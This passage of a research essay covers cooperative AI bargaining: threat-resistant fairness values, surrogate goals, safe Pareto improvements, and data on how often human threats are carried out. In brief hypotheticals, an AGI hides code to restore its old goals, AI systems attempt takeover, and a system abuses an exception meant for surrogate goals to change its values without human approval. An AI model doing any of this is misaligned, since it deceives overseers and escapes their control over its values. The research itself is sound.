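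DiGiovanni accepts that the procedure has these advantages once both sides have agreed to it, but doubts that both would agree. He imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and one called Clippy, which does not. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down in an ordinary confrontation, and expects a fight to do it little harm. Clippy declines the procedure because accepting it would give Friendly less to fear from a disagreement, and Friendly might then ask for more.

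Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy takes part than it would if Clippy declined. But to check this, Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have demanded in a situation that never happened. That may be much harder to verify than a promise about what Friendly will actually do.

### A bargaining solution that ignores the torture device

To coordinate on a fair outcome, Alice and Bob need a definition of fairness that doesn't reward threats, but the usual definitions do reward them. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses one of these, the CoCo value, which is based on an imagined contest where each side tries to maximize its own gain minus the other's. Suppose Alice can either leave Bob alone or do something that leaves her 10 worse off and him 80 worse off. In the contest she would harm him, because that puts her 70 ahead. The CoCo value gives her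 half of this lead, so Bob pays her 35, as in Nash's theory. If she built a device that hurt him more, he would have to pay more.

The ROSE value, proposed in 2022, removes this reward. Suppose only Alice can act and Bob can only pay her. The ROSE value gives Alice what she could get by doing what is best for herself, and gives Bob the rest of the largest total they could achieve together. Here Alice does best by leaving Bob alone, which is worth nothing to her, so he pays nothing. If she would gain 10 from the harmful action instead of losing 10, Bob would pay her 10 not to do it. The CoCo value would make him pay 45.

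For this simple case, the proposal includes a proof that its solution is the only one that meets five conditions. Each party must get at least as much as it could secure alone, and the two must not settle on an outcome that both could improve on. Adding a duplicate of an existing option must change nothing. The party that acts must never be worse off for having more options. Giving that party a way to hurt the other at no loss to itself must not change the outcome.

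When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages over which of them goes first. Alice receives

½*T* + ½(*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ),

where *T* is the largest total they could achieve together and *S*ₐ is the most she could extract by moving first. To find *S*ₐ, take each move she could make, work out the largest total still possible, and subtract the most Bob could then get by acting selfishly. A move that simply hurts Bob lowers both of these numbers by the same amount, so it doesn't help her. *S*ᵦ is the same figure for Bob.

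A baker who has already baked a loaf can hand it over or throw it away, and neither is worth anything to him. Surprisingly, the customer then pays one cent under the ROSE value, even if the ingredients cost a dollar. The formula treats keeping the loaf from someone who wants it much like hurting them to get money. To cover his costs, the baker has to agree on a price before he bakes.

The solution's inventor calls it threat-resistant, not threat-proof. Conditional threats remain a problem, because a plan to hurt Bob unless he cooperates is hard to distinguish from a plan to reward him if he does. The solution would also reward Alice for changing her preferences so that she enjoyed harming Bob. The probabilistic policy treats such a change as a threat.

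In games without money, there can be several ROSE outcomes, and Alice and Bob may each insist on a different one. ROSE's inventor suggested that they bargain over which to choose, then bargain again over any remaining disagreement, with each round guaranteeing both sides more than the last. The inventor had not proved that this works, and a commenter pointed out that one stubborn party could still threaten to destroy everything.

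Parties could reject even a perfect definition of fairness. DiGiovanni is more interested in why a party might reject every definition than in finding better ones. In the extortion example, the ROSE value gives Alice nothing, so she expects to do better by threatening Bob if she thinks there is more than an 18% chance that he will pay 45.

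## A target that redirects threats onto something harmless

Refusing most demands protects Bob only by deterring threats, so he suffers the full harm whenever someone threatens him anyway. A different proposal leaves Alice just as likely to threaten him and to follow through, but changes what she harms when she does.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. Burning it would cost her the same, and the threat is just as likely to get her what she wants, but if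 the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob loses nothing.

In this example, preventing the burning of money is a surrogate goal, one that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent originally cares about. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* was published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. According to it, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

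### The same threats with less harm

When Alice knew only that Bob's loss was between 0 and 100, she demanded 45, and Bob refused 45% of the time. He lost 34.9 on average, 24.75 from payments and 10.1 from harm he suffered after refusing.

Suppose Bob's agent treats some harmless act by Alice as being as bad as the real harm would be for Bob. If the harm would cost him 30, the agent counts the harmless act as a loss of 30 and refuses to pay 45. If it would cost him 70, the agent pays. As long as the harmless act also costs Alice 10, her prospects are the same as before, so she still demands 45 and still carries out 45% of her threats.

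| What Alice threatens | Execution rate | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real harm | 45% | 20.25 | 34.9 |
| The surrogate | 45% | 20.25 | 24.75 |

With the surrogate goal, Alice loses nothing and Bob saves 10.1. He would save more if she bargained badly. For example, if she demanded 80, 80% of targets would refuse and lose 40 on average, so he would save 32. Bob benefits without having to predict how often Alice will misjudge him.

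The surrogate goal doesn't reduce the 24.75 that Bob pays. It also requires him to let his agent act against his interests. Once Alice has threatened to burn her money, Bob would like the agent to refuse, since he doesn't care whether she burns it. But if Alice expected a refusal, she would threaten the advertisements instead. The agent therefore has to pay as often to protect the surrogate as it would to protect Bob, and Alice has to be able to tell that it will. Oesterheld and colleagues found that further training was much better than a simple instruction at getting language models to meet the first condition.

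### Designing a surrogate goal

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent that comes to care strongly about preventing any platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter from existing. Such spheres practically never occur, so the new goal doesn't distract the agent from its other ones. The agent could instead object to spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade.

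Alice might threaten both Bob's life and the sphere. When she doesn't know his breaking point, she gains by making her threats harsher, so threatening a single sphere might not be enough for her. Baumann suggests a surrogate with no upper limit. If the agent minded larger spheres more, Alice could raise the stakes by threatening a bigger one, and she would have less reason to threaten real harm as well.

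Baumann argues that threats against the surrogate goal should be exactly as attractive to Alice as threats against the original goal. If they were less attractive, threateners might punish agents for adopting surrogate goals. They would aim the punishment at the original goal, because that is all an agent cares about when it decides whether to adopt a surrogate. If threats against the surrogate were more attractive, threateners would make more of them. This could easily happen, since threats to make a sphere are legal, unlike death threats. In the example above, Bob would be worse off overall if his surrogate goal led to 41% more threats, even though he would no longer suffer the threatened harm.

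This balance is hard to get right if Alice knows things that Bob doesn't. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, for instance because of how third parties would react. Suppose Alice would lose 10 by making the sphere and either 5 or 15 by harming Bob. If her loss from harming him is 5, she gains 22.6 on average by threatening him directly and only 20.25 by threatening the surrogate, so she ignores the surrogate.

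Bob could respond by making his agent treat the sphere as 10% worse than the real harm. Alice would then gain 22.7 by threatening the sphere, so she would switch to it. But if harming Bob would have cost her 15, she also gains 22.7, up from 18.1 without the surrogate goal. If the two costs are equally likely, Bob's average loss per threat falls from 34.8 to 27.3, but extortion becomes more profitable for Alice.

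Baumann describes a further problem when several targets care about the same thing. Suppose Bob's relatives also want him to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. Alice can pressure the whole family at once by threatening Bob's life, but only one person by threatening a surrogate. The relatives could agree on a shared surrogate, but each might prefer an unusual one of their own because it would attract fewer threats.

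### AI systems that change their own goals

An AI system might adopt a surrogate goal without being told to. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss when an AGI would change what it wants. Usually it would not, because an AGI that wants paperclips expects to get fewer of them if it stops wanting them. In most exceptions, three conditions would probably hold: the AGI expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goals. An AGI far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to change its goals.

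One of their examples is close to a surrogate goal. An AGI that wants paperclips expects to meet hostile agents, so it visibly gives itself a strong aversion to green paperclips. Agents that want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips. Baumann considers a similar variant, in which the threatener's punishment brings about something good, but calls it particularly brittle.

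Miller and colleagues also describe an AGI that resists blackmail by making itself strongly averse to giving in. This is closer to the policy of refusal, and the AGI would have the same difficulty telling threats from ordinary trade. An AGI could also make itself unable to bear getting less than $80 when dividing $100. It would do well against most other agents, but two such agents would fail to agree and both get nothing.

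Changing an agent's goals works only if the change lasts. Miller and colleagues point out that an AGI could hide code that later restores its old goals, and that other agents would worry about this. A surrogate goal gives an agent another reason to change again, because it could escape a threat by no longer caring about the sphere, or by adopting a second surrogate to protect the first. Baumann suggests that the agent could also be made to care about keeping its new goals. An updateless agent would not have to change its goals, since it could treat threats against the sphere as serious because that was the best policy to adopt in advance.

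### Improving a bargain without predicting it

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed the general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*.

In the main example, two countries want the same desert for its oil. Each can send an army or only its leader, and can either claim the desert or give it up. An army can invade a country that has not raised one, so each country does better to raise an army whatever the other does. If both then claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. Neither parliament can predict what the commissions will do.

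Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the parliaments tell their commissions to send only leaders and to treat two competing claims as if they would lead to war.

| | Both claim the desert | Only one claims it | Neither claims it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With armies | −3 each | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| With leaders, as the commissions score it | −3 each | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 1 each |
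| With leaders, as the countries value it | 1 each | 2 for the claimant, 0 for the other | 1 each |

The commissions face the same payoffs as they would with armies, so they should make the same choices. They will both claim the desert exactly when there would have been a war, but each country then gets 1 instead of −3. In the equilibrium where both commissions behave alike, each claims the desert a quarter of the time, so the claims conflict one time in 16. The countries gain however often this happens, so they don't need to agree on how likely it is.

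The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names and context can matter, but leave such cases out of the theory. The first assumption can also fail if the commissions can make further commitments of their own.

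Each parliament must make its instructions depend on the other's, because a country that sent only its leader could be invaded by one that sent an army. One solution is for each country to submit a program that reads the other's. If the other program is of the same kind, the commission plays the harmless version. Otherwise, it sends an army and claims the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any safe Pareto improvement can be an equilibrium between such programs, provided each side would by default get at least as much as it could secure on its own. There may be other equilibria.

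Parties that can't read each other's programs might rely on promises they can check afterwards. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on such promises, including promises to disarm by giving up certain actions.

Sometimes only one party has to change its instructions, as when Bob gives his agent a surrogate goal. But someone who can bind an agent this way could instead bind it to make a greedy demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that others may be committed to resisting such demands, or may want a reputation for resisting them, whereas a reputation for accepting safe Pareto improvements would usually be an advantage.

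### Simulating the war

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes another scheme, called simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they otherwise would. If they fail to agree, they simulate the war they would have fought and abide by the result. If they know each side's chance of winning, they could instead hold a lottery with the same odds.

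In the 60/40 example, each system thought there was a 10% chance that the other would demand 60. Both demanded 60, and both ended up 100 worse off. If they had agreed to a simulated war that gave each an even chance of winning all 100 units, their demands would still have conflicted, but each would have received 50 on average.

Demands might rise, as with the earlier rule for softening clashes. A party that expects to get 50 from a clash always does better by demanding 60 than 40, so every encounter could end in a simulated war. A simulated war does no harm if both parties have agreed to it, but if Alice demands 60 because she expects a simulation and Bob has not agreed to one, they may fight a real war.

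### Why either side might decline

A safe Pareto improvement leaves both parties better off than their original strategies would, but DiGiovanni gives three reasons why a party might not want to take part. It might fear that the other participants will bargain harder because it has made conflict less harmful. It might also fear that parties who opt out will bargain harder against it. Finally, the parties may disagree about which improvement to use. For example, a country with a 70% chance of winning a war might accept only a lottery with those odds, while its rival accepts only a 50-50 lottery.

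Bob could avoid the first problem by joining only if Alice's demands satisfy participation independence, meaning that they are the same as if he had not joined. His bargaining position would then be no worse than if he had refused.

Some researchers would also require foreknowledge independence, which means that Alice makes the same demands she would have made if she had known beforehand that Bob would not take part. Suppose she has to lock in a demand without knowing whether he has agreed to simulate any war. She thinks there is a 30% chance that he will demand 60 and a 90% chance that he has agreed to the simulation. Demanding 60 is then worth 52.5 to her on average, so she prefers it to demanding 40. If she had known that he would not take part, demanding 60 would have been worth only 12, so she would have demanded 40.

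Alice's demand doesn't depend on what Bob does, so it satisfies participation independence. But she demands more than she would have had she known he would refuse, so it violates foreknowledge independence. By her own estimates, her demand carries a 3% risk of a real clash, while demanding 40 would have carried none. DiGiovanni considers the argument for requiring foreknowledge independence less clear, but notes that the requirement prevents a scheme from making conflict with outsiders more likely.

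### When each party would choose to take part

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show that parties would choose to take part in such an arrangement under certain conditions. In their model, each party submits a program that can read the other's. Each party does what seems best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong, so clashes are still possible.

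Their solution uses "renegotiation programs". Each contains an ordinary bargaining program, called the default, and checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same replacement, one at least as good for both sides, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

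In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands an equal share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if these conflict, each will try to take over without such a device. They would still be in conflict, but would avoid the worst way of fighting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party prefers to use some renegotiation program, as long as it is certain that nobody will punish it for doing so. They assume that a party chooses renegotiation when it would do equally well without it. The parties must still agree on a replacement outcome, so each submits a list of acceptable ones. If the lists overlap, the programs choose a shared outcome for which no other shared outcome is better for both parties.

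Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, any division is possible, and a clash would leave each 100 worse off. Bob's worst efficient outcome is to concede everything and get 0. Alice can add to her list the outcomes that give him exactly 0 and give her 0 or more. Adding them gives Bob no reason to hold out, because he could already get 0 by conceding everything. If Bob does the same, both lists include the outcome where each gets 0. Each party makes its list depend on the other's so that this fallback doesn't replace a better outcome they would otherwise have reached.

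Each party therefore does at least as well as in its worst efficient outcome, which here means getting 0 instead of losing 100. The guarantee goes no further because Alice may have reason not to offer more. If she offered Bob 30 if they clashed, he might hold out for it and refuse divisions that she preferred. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, give the example of mutually assured destruction. If both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, they will avoid annihilation.

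The guarantee doesn't help Bob when Alice demands 45 without knowing his breaking point. He refuses only if he would lose less than 45 from the harm, so he is already better off than if he had conceded. A surrogate goal would reduce his average loss by 10.1, while the guarantee would not reduce it at all. The guarantee therefore protects against the most destructive conflicts, and it protects a party less if that party would find conceding everything almost as bad as fighting.

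### Weak points in the proof

The proof assumes that parties commit independently of each other, can read each other's programs exactly, and know how much each outcome is worth to everyone. Macé and colleagues expect it would be straightforward to extend the result to parties with private information, using the conditional disclosure described earlier. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't require simultaneous commitments either, but says this needs more careful checking.

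DiGiovanni is less sure about the assumption that nobody will punish renegotiation. If Alice offers a fallback only to rivals who don't bargain harder because of it, Bob would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But Bob might avoid looking closely at her program for fear that she would exploit him, and base his demand only on a rough fact, such as whether she uses these schemes at all. He might then demand more from everyone who does. The published program also offers its fallback without this condition, which gives rivals an incentive to renegotiate more aggressively. DiGiovanni thinks adding the condition would fix the problem, but hasn't yet confirmed this formally.

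The programs must also be able to verify what the other side would have done in circumstances that never arose. Otherwise, Alice cannot tell whether Bob is asking for more because she offered a fallback. Verification might be easier with surrogate goals. If Bob gave his agent a surrogate goal and let it make all the decisions, Alice might only need to check that the agent had that goal.

### Commitments that rule the schemes out

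This advantage of surrogate goals may depend on adopting them before deciding how to bargain. If Bob's agent already has the surrogate goal, it has something to lose from every threat and will be careful about provoking one. But if Bob decides first, knowing that he will later adopt a surrogate goal, he can be as stubborn as he likes, because he expects any threat to target something he doesn't care about. Alice would then have a reason to ignore the surrogate.

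DiGiovanni expects AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort to promote them, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Systems that become more capable in general may not reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining, and they or the people directing them could make hasty commitments that rule these improvements out. Commitment races would make such commitments more likely.

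Rules that people adopt for other safety reasons could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who prohibit a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human. The exception would need careful wording, since a system that wanted to change its values for other reasons could claim that the exception applied.

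## Records of human threats: sanctions, military ultimatums, kidnappings and strikes

In the Alice and Bob examples, the execution rate ranges from zero to 98%, depending on what they know and what they have committed to. Researchers have compiled records of how real threats turned out in economic sanctions, military ultimatums, kidnappings and strikes.

A threat can end with the target conceding, the threatener carrying it out, or the threatener backing down. Most of the researchers wanted to know how often threats work, not how often threateners carry them out. If 40% of threats succeed, threateners could carry out anywhere from none to 60% of all threats, depending on how many back down when the target refuses.

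### Economic sanctions

The largest record is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its 1,412 cases, in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to make another state change its policies. The sanctions range from tariffs and cuts in aid to blockades. The team searched news archives for possible cases and summarized each one, and coders classified the cases from the summaries.

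Senders imposed sanctions in 845 of 1,412 cases, or 60%, and only threatened them in the rest. Some of the 845 were imposed without a prior threat, so senders carried out less than 60% of their threats. If there were 200 such cases, senders carried out 645 of 1,212 threats, or 53%. That fits Game Theory 101's lecture notes *The TIES Database*, which report that states didn't impose the sanctions they threatened in almost half of cases.

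In 262 cases, the target gave in at least partly or the two sides negotiated a settlement before any sanctions began. That leaves about 305 cases in which the sender backed down, the dispute ended in stalemate, or the outcome is unknown. Assuming 1,212 threats, senders therefore carried out about 53%, obtained a concession or settlement in 22%, and mostly abandoned the other 25%.

Carrying out the threat often didn't end the bargaining. At least 314 of the 845 imposed sanctions later led to a concession or a settlement. Sanctions do harm until someone gives way, and about half of the cases with a known end date ended within a year.

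The coding rules affect these figures. Even a single legislator's statement that sanctions are possible counts as a threat. Many of these threats were much weaker than Alice's, so the execution rate might be higher for threats to which the sender was firmly committed. The coders closed a case if the news did not mention the threat for a year, and counted any later threat as a new case, so one long dispute could produce several abandoned threats.

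Morgan and colleagues also left out most standing threats, such as the American law that provides for sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorists. Most states never come close to triggering that law. Counting every state covered by such laws as threatened would have made the share of threats carried out tiny.

### Military ultimatums

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change the status quo and threatened military force if it refused. "Compellent" is Schelling's term for a threat meant to make someone act rather than deter them from acting. The dataset includes only threats with an explicit demand for a material change, and it excludes threats made during wars and threats against rebels or other non-state groups.

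The targets complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41%. The other 59% include partial concessions, attacks and bluffs. Sechser also recorded whether the threatening state used force, but the article gives only how often threats succeeded, not how often states carried them out.

Some of these threats may not have been attempts to bargain. Sechser points out that a leader may intend to attack whatever the answer, or may make harsh demands hoping for a refusal that would justify a war, as Austria did with Serbia in 1914. Sechser kept such cases in the dataset because it is often clear only in hindsight that the demands were insincere. Including them would raise the share of threats carried out, although a leader who wants a war is not making a threat in Alice's sense.

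Stronger states' threats succeeded less often. States that spent more on their military than their target did succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that spent less. Nuclear states succeeded 18% of the time against targets without nuclear weapons, compared with 46% for other threats. Sechser suggests that giving in to a powerful state does more damage to the target's reputation. This resembles the case in which Bob refused to pay 60 because he expected further demands. Another possible explanation is that weak states threaten only when they expect to succeed.

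Threats also succeeded more often when the threatening state mobilized troops or made some other show of force (50% of the time, compared with 12.5% without one). But *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' threats since 1970 that drew on more than 124,000 archival documents, casts doubt on the theory that costly signals of this kind make threats work.

### Kidnapping for ransom

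Of the four kinds of threat, kidnapping is the most similar to the AI threats that worry people, because the kidnapper threatens to hurt someone the target cares about. If we count the threat as carried out when the kidnapper kills the hostage, kidnappers carry out their threats fairly rarely. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* (2018) reports an estimate by the economist Anja Shortland that hostages in kidnappings for money had a 9% risk of dying during negotiations without kidnap insurance and a 2% risk with it. The Week's *The weird world of kidnapping insurance* gives similar survival rates of about 97.5% with professional negotiators and 90% overall.

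These figures count deaths, which may include those from illness or during rescue attempts. They also don't separate kidnappers who were paid from those who released the hostage without payment.

*Detecting the Determinants and Trajectories of Homicide Among Ransom Kidnappings* (Guerette, Pires and Shariati, 2018) examined 9,469 ransom kidnappings in Colombia from 2002 to 2011. It cites an earlier study of a very large set of records, which found that kidnappers killed about 5% of victims. The paper reasoned that killings done in anger would show few patterns, but it found that the risk of death varied with the victim, the kidnappers and the circumstances. This suggests that at least some kidnappers chose whom to kill. Professional negotiators say that inexperienced kidnappers are more likely to kill.

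Not every death in Nigeria's kidnapping figures is an executed threat. Nairametrics (2026) reported that the consultancy SBM Intelligence counted 7,825 people abducted and at least 1,142 killed between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 900 of the dead were civilians, or more than 11 for every 100 people abducted, according to Africanews (2026). But some of these civilians may have died in the raids, before anyone had asked for a ransom. In the previous year, 180 of the 762 dead were kidnappers and 19 were security agents, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *4,722 kidnapped, ₦2.57bn paid by Nigerians in 12 months*.

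Political hostage-taking shows what can happen when a target refuses to pay. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups had taken hostage since 2001. Their captors murdered 90 of them, or about 8%. They murdered 55 of the 362 hostages (15%) from the United States and the United Kingdom, which had strict policies against concessions, and about 4% of those from all other countries.

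A policy of refusal is supposed to make up for this by discouraging kidnappers, but New America found no clear evidence that it did. The United States had the most hostages, with 225, followed by Italy with 148. These totals don't settle the question because they don't account for how many Americans and Italians were in dangerous places. Some groups also had political reasons to kill Americans, whatever US policy was. France offers a partial check within a single country. It became less willing to pay in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in the database came after a failed rescue attempt that year. But France also attempted more rescues, which caused some of the deaths.

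### Strikes

When a union's contract expires, it can strike or keep working under the old terms while it negotiates. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, call the second option a holdout. In their model, the union doesn't know how much the firm is willing to pay, and a dispute reveals this because a firm that can afford less takes longer to settle. They found that strikes were more likely after real wages or unemployment fell.

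Strikes took place in roughly 10% of American contract negotiations in the 1980s, according to *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations*. The paper estimates that banning firms from replacing strikers would have raised the 1982–1989 strike rate by 3 percentage points, or 30%. It also found that unions struck less when the firm was more likely to replace them. This matches Alice's example, in which she carries out fewer threats when doing so is worse for her.

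The 10% figure is the share of negotiations that led to strikes, not the share of strike threats that unions carried out. If every negotiation involves an unspoken threat to strike, the two shares are equal. If unions seriously threatened to strike in only half of negotiations, they carried out 20% of their threats. Holdouts are also hard to classify because the union has backed down from striking but may still be putting pressure on the firm.

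### The records side by side

| Threats | Target conceded | Threat carried out | Threatener backed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, 1945–2005 | About 22%, including settlements | About 53% | About 25%, including stalemates and unknown outcomes |
| Military ultimatums, 1918–2001 | 41% in full | Not reported | Not reported |
| Kidnappings with insurance | Not reported | About 2% | Not reported |
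| Kidnappings without insurance | Not reported | About 9% | Not reported |
| Western hostages of armed groups, 2001–2016 | Not reported | About 8% | Not reported |
| American contract negotiations, 1982–1989 | Not reported | About 10% | Not reported |

Kidnappers may carry out their threats less often than governments that threaten sanctions because killing a hostage leaves them with nothing to trade. A government that imposes sanctions can still offer to lift them. Threats also differ greatly in how much harm they do, and many sanctions concern trade disputes, so the high rate for sanctions is weak evidence of how often threateners do something terrible.

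### Threats that leave no record

A threat that works before anyone states it publicly is unlikely to appear in any of these datasets. Morgan, Bapat and colleagues explain on their project's website that sanctions looked ineffective partly because researchers had studied only imposed sanctions. In their model, a target that would give in to sanctions usually gives in to the threat, so governments mostly impose sanctions on targets that will resist them. TIES includes threats to address this problem, but it may still miss cases in which a target changes its policy because it expects a threat. If 1,000 such cases were missing from the record, the execution rate for sanctions would be 29% instead of 53%.

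Protection money is an extreme case, because companies pay it in response to a kidnapping threat that nobody records. *Held to Ransom* (Shortland, 2019), an article on the insured market, reports that companies working in lawless areas often pay whoever holds power there to leave their staff alone. Shortland finds that kidnapping is common mainly where armed groups are fighting over territory or where the local power is a designated terrorist group. In the first case, people don't know whom to pay or how much. In the second, sanctions make such payments almost impossible.

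Kidnap victims' families also often hide what happened. *Express Kidnappings* estimates that 70% to 90% of kidnappings go unreported. If four in five went unreported in Colombia and kidnappers killed none of those victims, the death rate would fall from 5% to 1%. It would stay at 5% if unreported kidnappings were as deadly as reported ones. SBM compiled its Nigerian figures from news reports, interviews and public information, and considers them conservative because many families never disclose a ransom (Polity, 2026).

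Threateners also choose whom to threaten. If they avoid targets that seem certain to refuse, they will carry out a smaller share of their threats than if they chose targets at random. But they also have no need to threaten targets that would obviously give in without being asked, so explicit threats may be concentrated in disputes where the outcome is most in doubt. This would raise the share carried out, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

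Selection can also distort comparisons between threats. Sechser cites Fearon's finding that attempts to protect another state may fail more often when the protector and that state are formal allies. The alliance discourages most attackers, so the few that go ahead are unusually determined. Similarly, captors who didn't expect a ransom may have taken most of the American and British hostages in New America's database, because the two governments' policy of refusing to pay had discouraged other kidnappers. This would raise the murder rate among those hostages even if the policy reduced the total number of murders.

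Wars are hard to hide, so the number of threats that are carried out may be easier to estimate than the share. But not every war carries out a threat. Sechser criticizes an earlier dataset for treating every war between states as a failed threat, including the 1973 surprise attack on Israel, which came without any demand.

### Why insured kidnappings rarely end in a killing

Insurers deal with many kidnappings, while a hostage's family bargains desperately over one. About 20 firms sell or reinsure kidnap insurance through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where insurers share information and agree on standards. These firms make money only if kidnappings are rare, hostages come home and ransoms stay low, since a high ransom attracts more kidnappers.

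Insurers therefore pay for specialists who advise the family or employer during negotiations. Shortland describes the main rules they follow:

- They never offer more money in response to a threat of violence. If they did, the kidnappers would repeat the threat and escalate until it stopped working.
- They prefer a relatively poor party, such as the family, to conduct the negotiation, so that the kidnappers expect less.
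- They take their time, and let the kidnappers apply pressure until the offers rise too slowly to cover the cost of holding the hostage.
- They aim for a final ransom that leaves the kidnappers with no profit.

Over time, kidnappers and hostages' families learn what to expect. Shortland reports that for many years pirates in the Niger Delta reliably returned hostages within a week for about $10,000. When both sides know the going price, the kidnappers don't have to guess how much the family can pay.

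Alice only needed later targets to believe her threats, but a kidnapper also needs families to believe that he will release the hostage if they pay. Shortland told The Week that kidnappers treat hostages well because their business would otherwise decline, and some have written codes of conduct and issued receipts. Killing a hostage whose family is still negotiating would damage a kidnapper's reputation for releasing hostages.

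The kidnap insurance system depends on insurers resisting the temptation to settle quickly for a high ransom and leave the others to face the consequences. The Economist reports that an insurer whose negotiators behave irresponsibly risks exclusion from the Lloyd's market and its information on prices. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom* (2017) describes Lloyd's as a club that does some of what a government or monopoly insurer would otherwise do.

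Governments have no such club. Shortland argues that French officials, for example, pay high ransoms to free their own citizens without considering the cost to Switzerland or Germany. Other governments refuse to pay. When captors hold hostages from several countries, Shortland writes, they often torture or kill those whose governments won't negotiate, to put pressure on the governments that will. The extortionist with twenty targets used the same tactic.

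Insurers deserve credit for only part of the difference between a 9% and a 2% risk of death. Insured hostages are mostly employees of large companies, and their captors may take better care of them because they expect more money. Insurers also make their customers take precautions. But kidnappers rarely know whether a hostage is insured, so they probably aren't responding to the insurance itself. The way professionals negotiate could well account for much of the remaining difference.

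The kidnap insurance system works only in certain conditions. For example, insurers are not allowed to help pay a ransom to a designated terrorist group. The system has also been hard to copy for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Shortland's *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports that participants in a ransomware workshop agreed that the kidnapping protocols could not serve as a blueprint. The cyber insurance market was growing and highly competitive, and had not created institutions that put the common good ahead of individual interests.

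### What would be different for AI systems

Alice harmed 45% of her targets because she didn't know their breaking points, and the human records also suggest that uncertainty leads to threats being carried out. *Replication Data for: Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* found that threats did better compared with imposed sanctions when there was less uncertainty. AI systems that could prove facts about themselves, and chose to, might therefore carry out fewer threats than states do.

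Human leaders often make threats credible through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat. The evidence that this works is mixed. The same study of sanctions, which used a country's level of democracy to measure audience costs, found that threats did better relative to imposed sanctions where those costs were higher. But in Sechser's data, military threats succeeded 40% of the time when democracies made them and 42% when other states did.

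AI systems with verifiable commitments wouldn't need audience costs to make their threats credible, but they might be unable to back down. In about a quarter of sanctions cases, the sender seems to have let the threat drop or the dispute stalled. If every sender had been irrevocably bound and the targets had still refused, the execution rate would have been as high as 78%. But if the targets had seen that the senders were bound, many might have conceded, including some that actually suffered sanctions. We can't tell from the human record which effect would be larger, because governments could hardly ever bind themselves that firmly.

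Copying AI models could make it easier to create something like Lloyd's. A developer that used the same model in thousands of negotiations would be a repeat player in all of them. It could refuse to reward threats, and it would face the further threats that any generous payment encouraged. However, two rival developers might behave more like the French and Swiss governments, each leaving the other to deal with the threats that its payments encourage. A mistake in a widely copied policy would also affect every negotiation that used it.

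A kidnapper with one hostage has a strong reason to keep that person alive, while a captor with hostages from several countries can kill one and still bargain with the rest. An AI system might be more like the second captor if it could create many copies of the conscious beings it threatens to harm. Human restraint in kidnappings may therefore be a poor guide to whether such a system would carry out its threats.

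Delay also protects the targets of threats. Negotiators in kidnappings use it to wear down the kidnappers, who have to hide and feed a hostage while the police look for them. Two AI systems might finish bargaining in seconds, which would remove this protection, and the threatener might lose almost nothing by holding out. But an AI system would not have to panic when threatened, whereas much of the adviser's work in a kidnapping is to stop frightened relatives from offering more.

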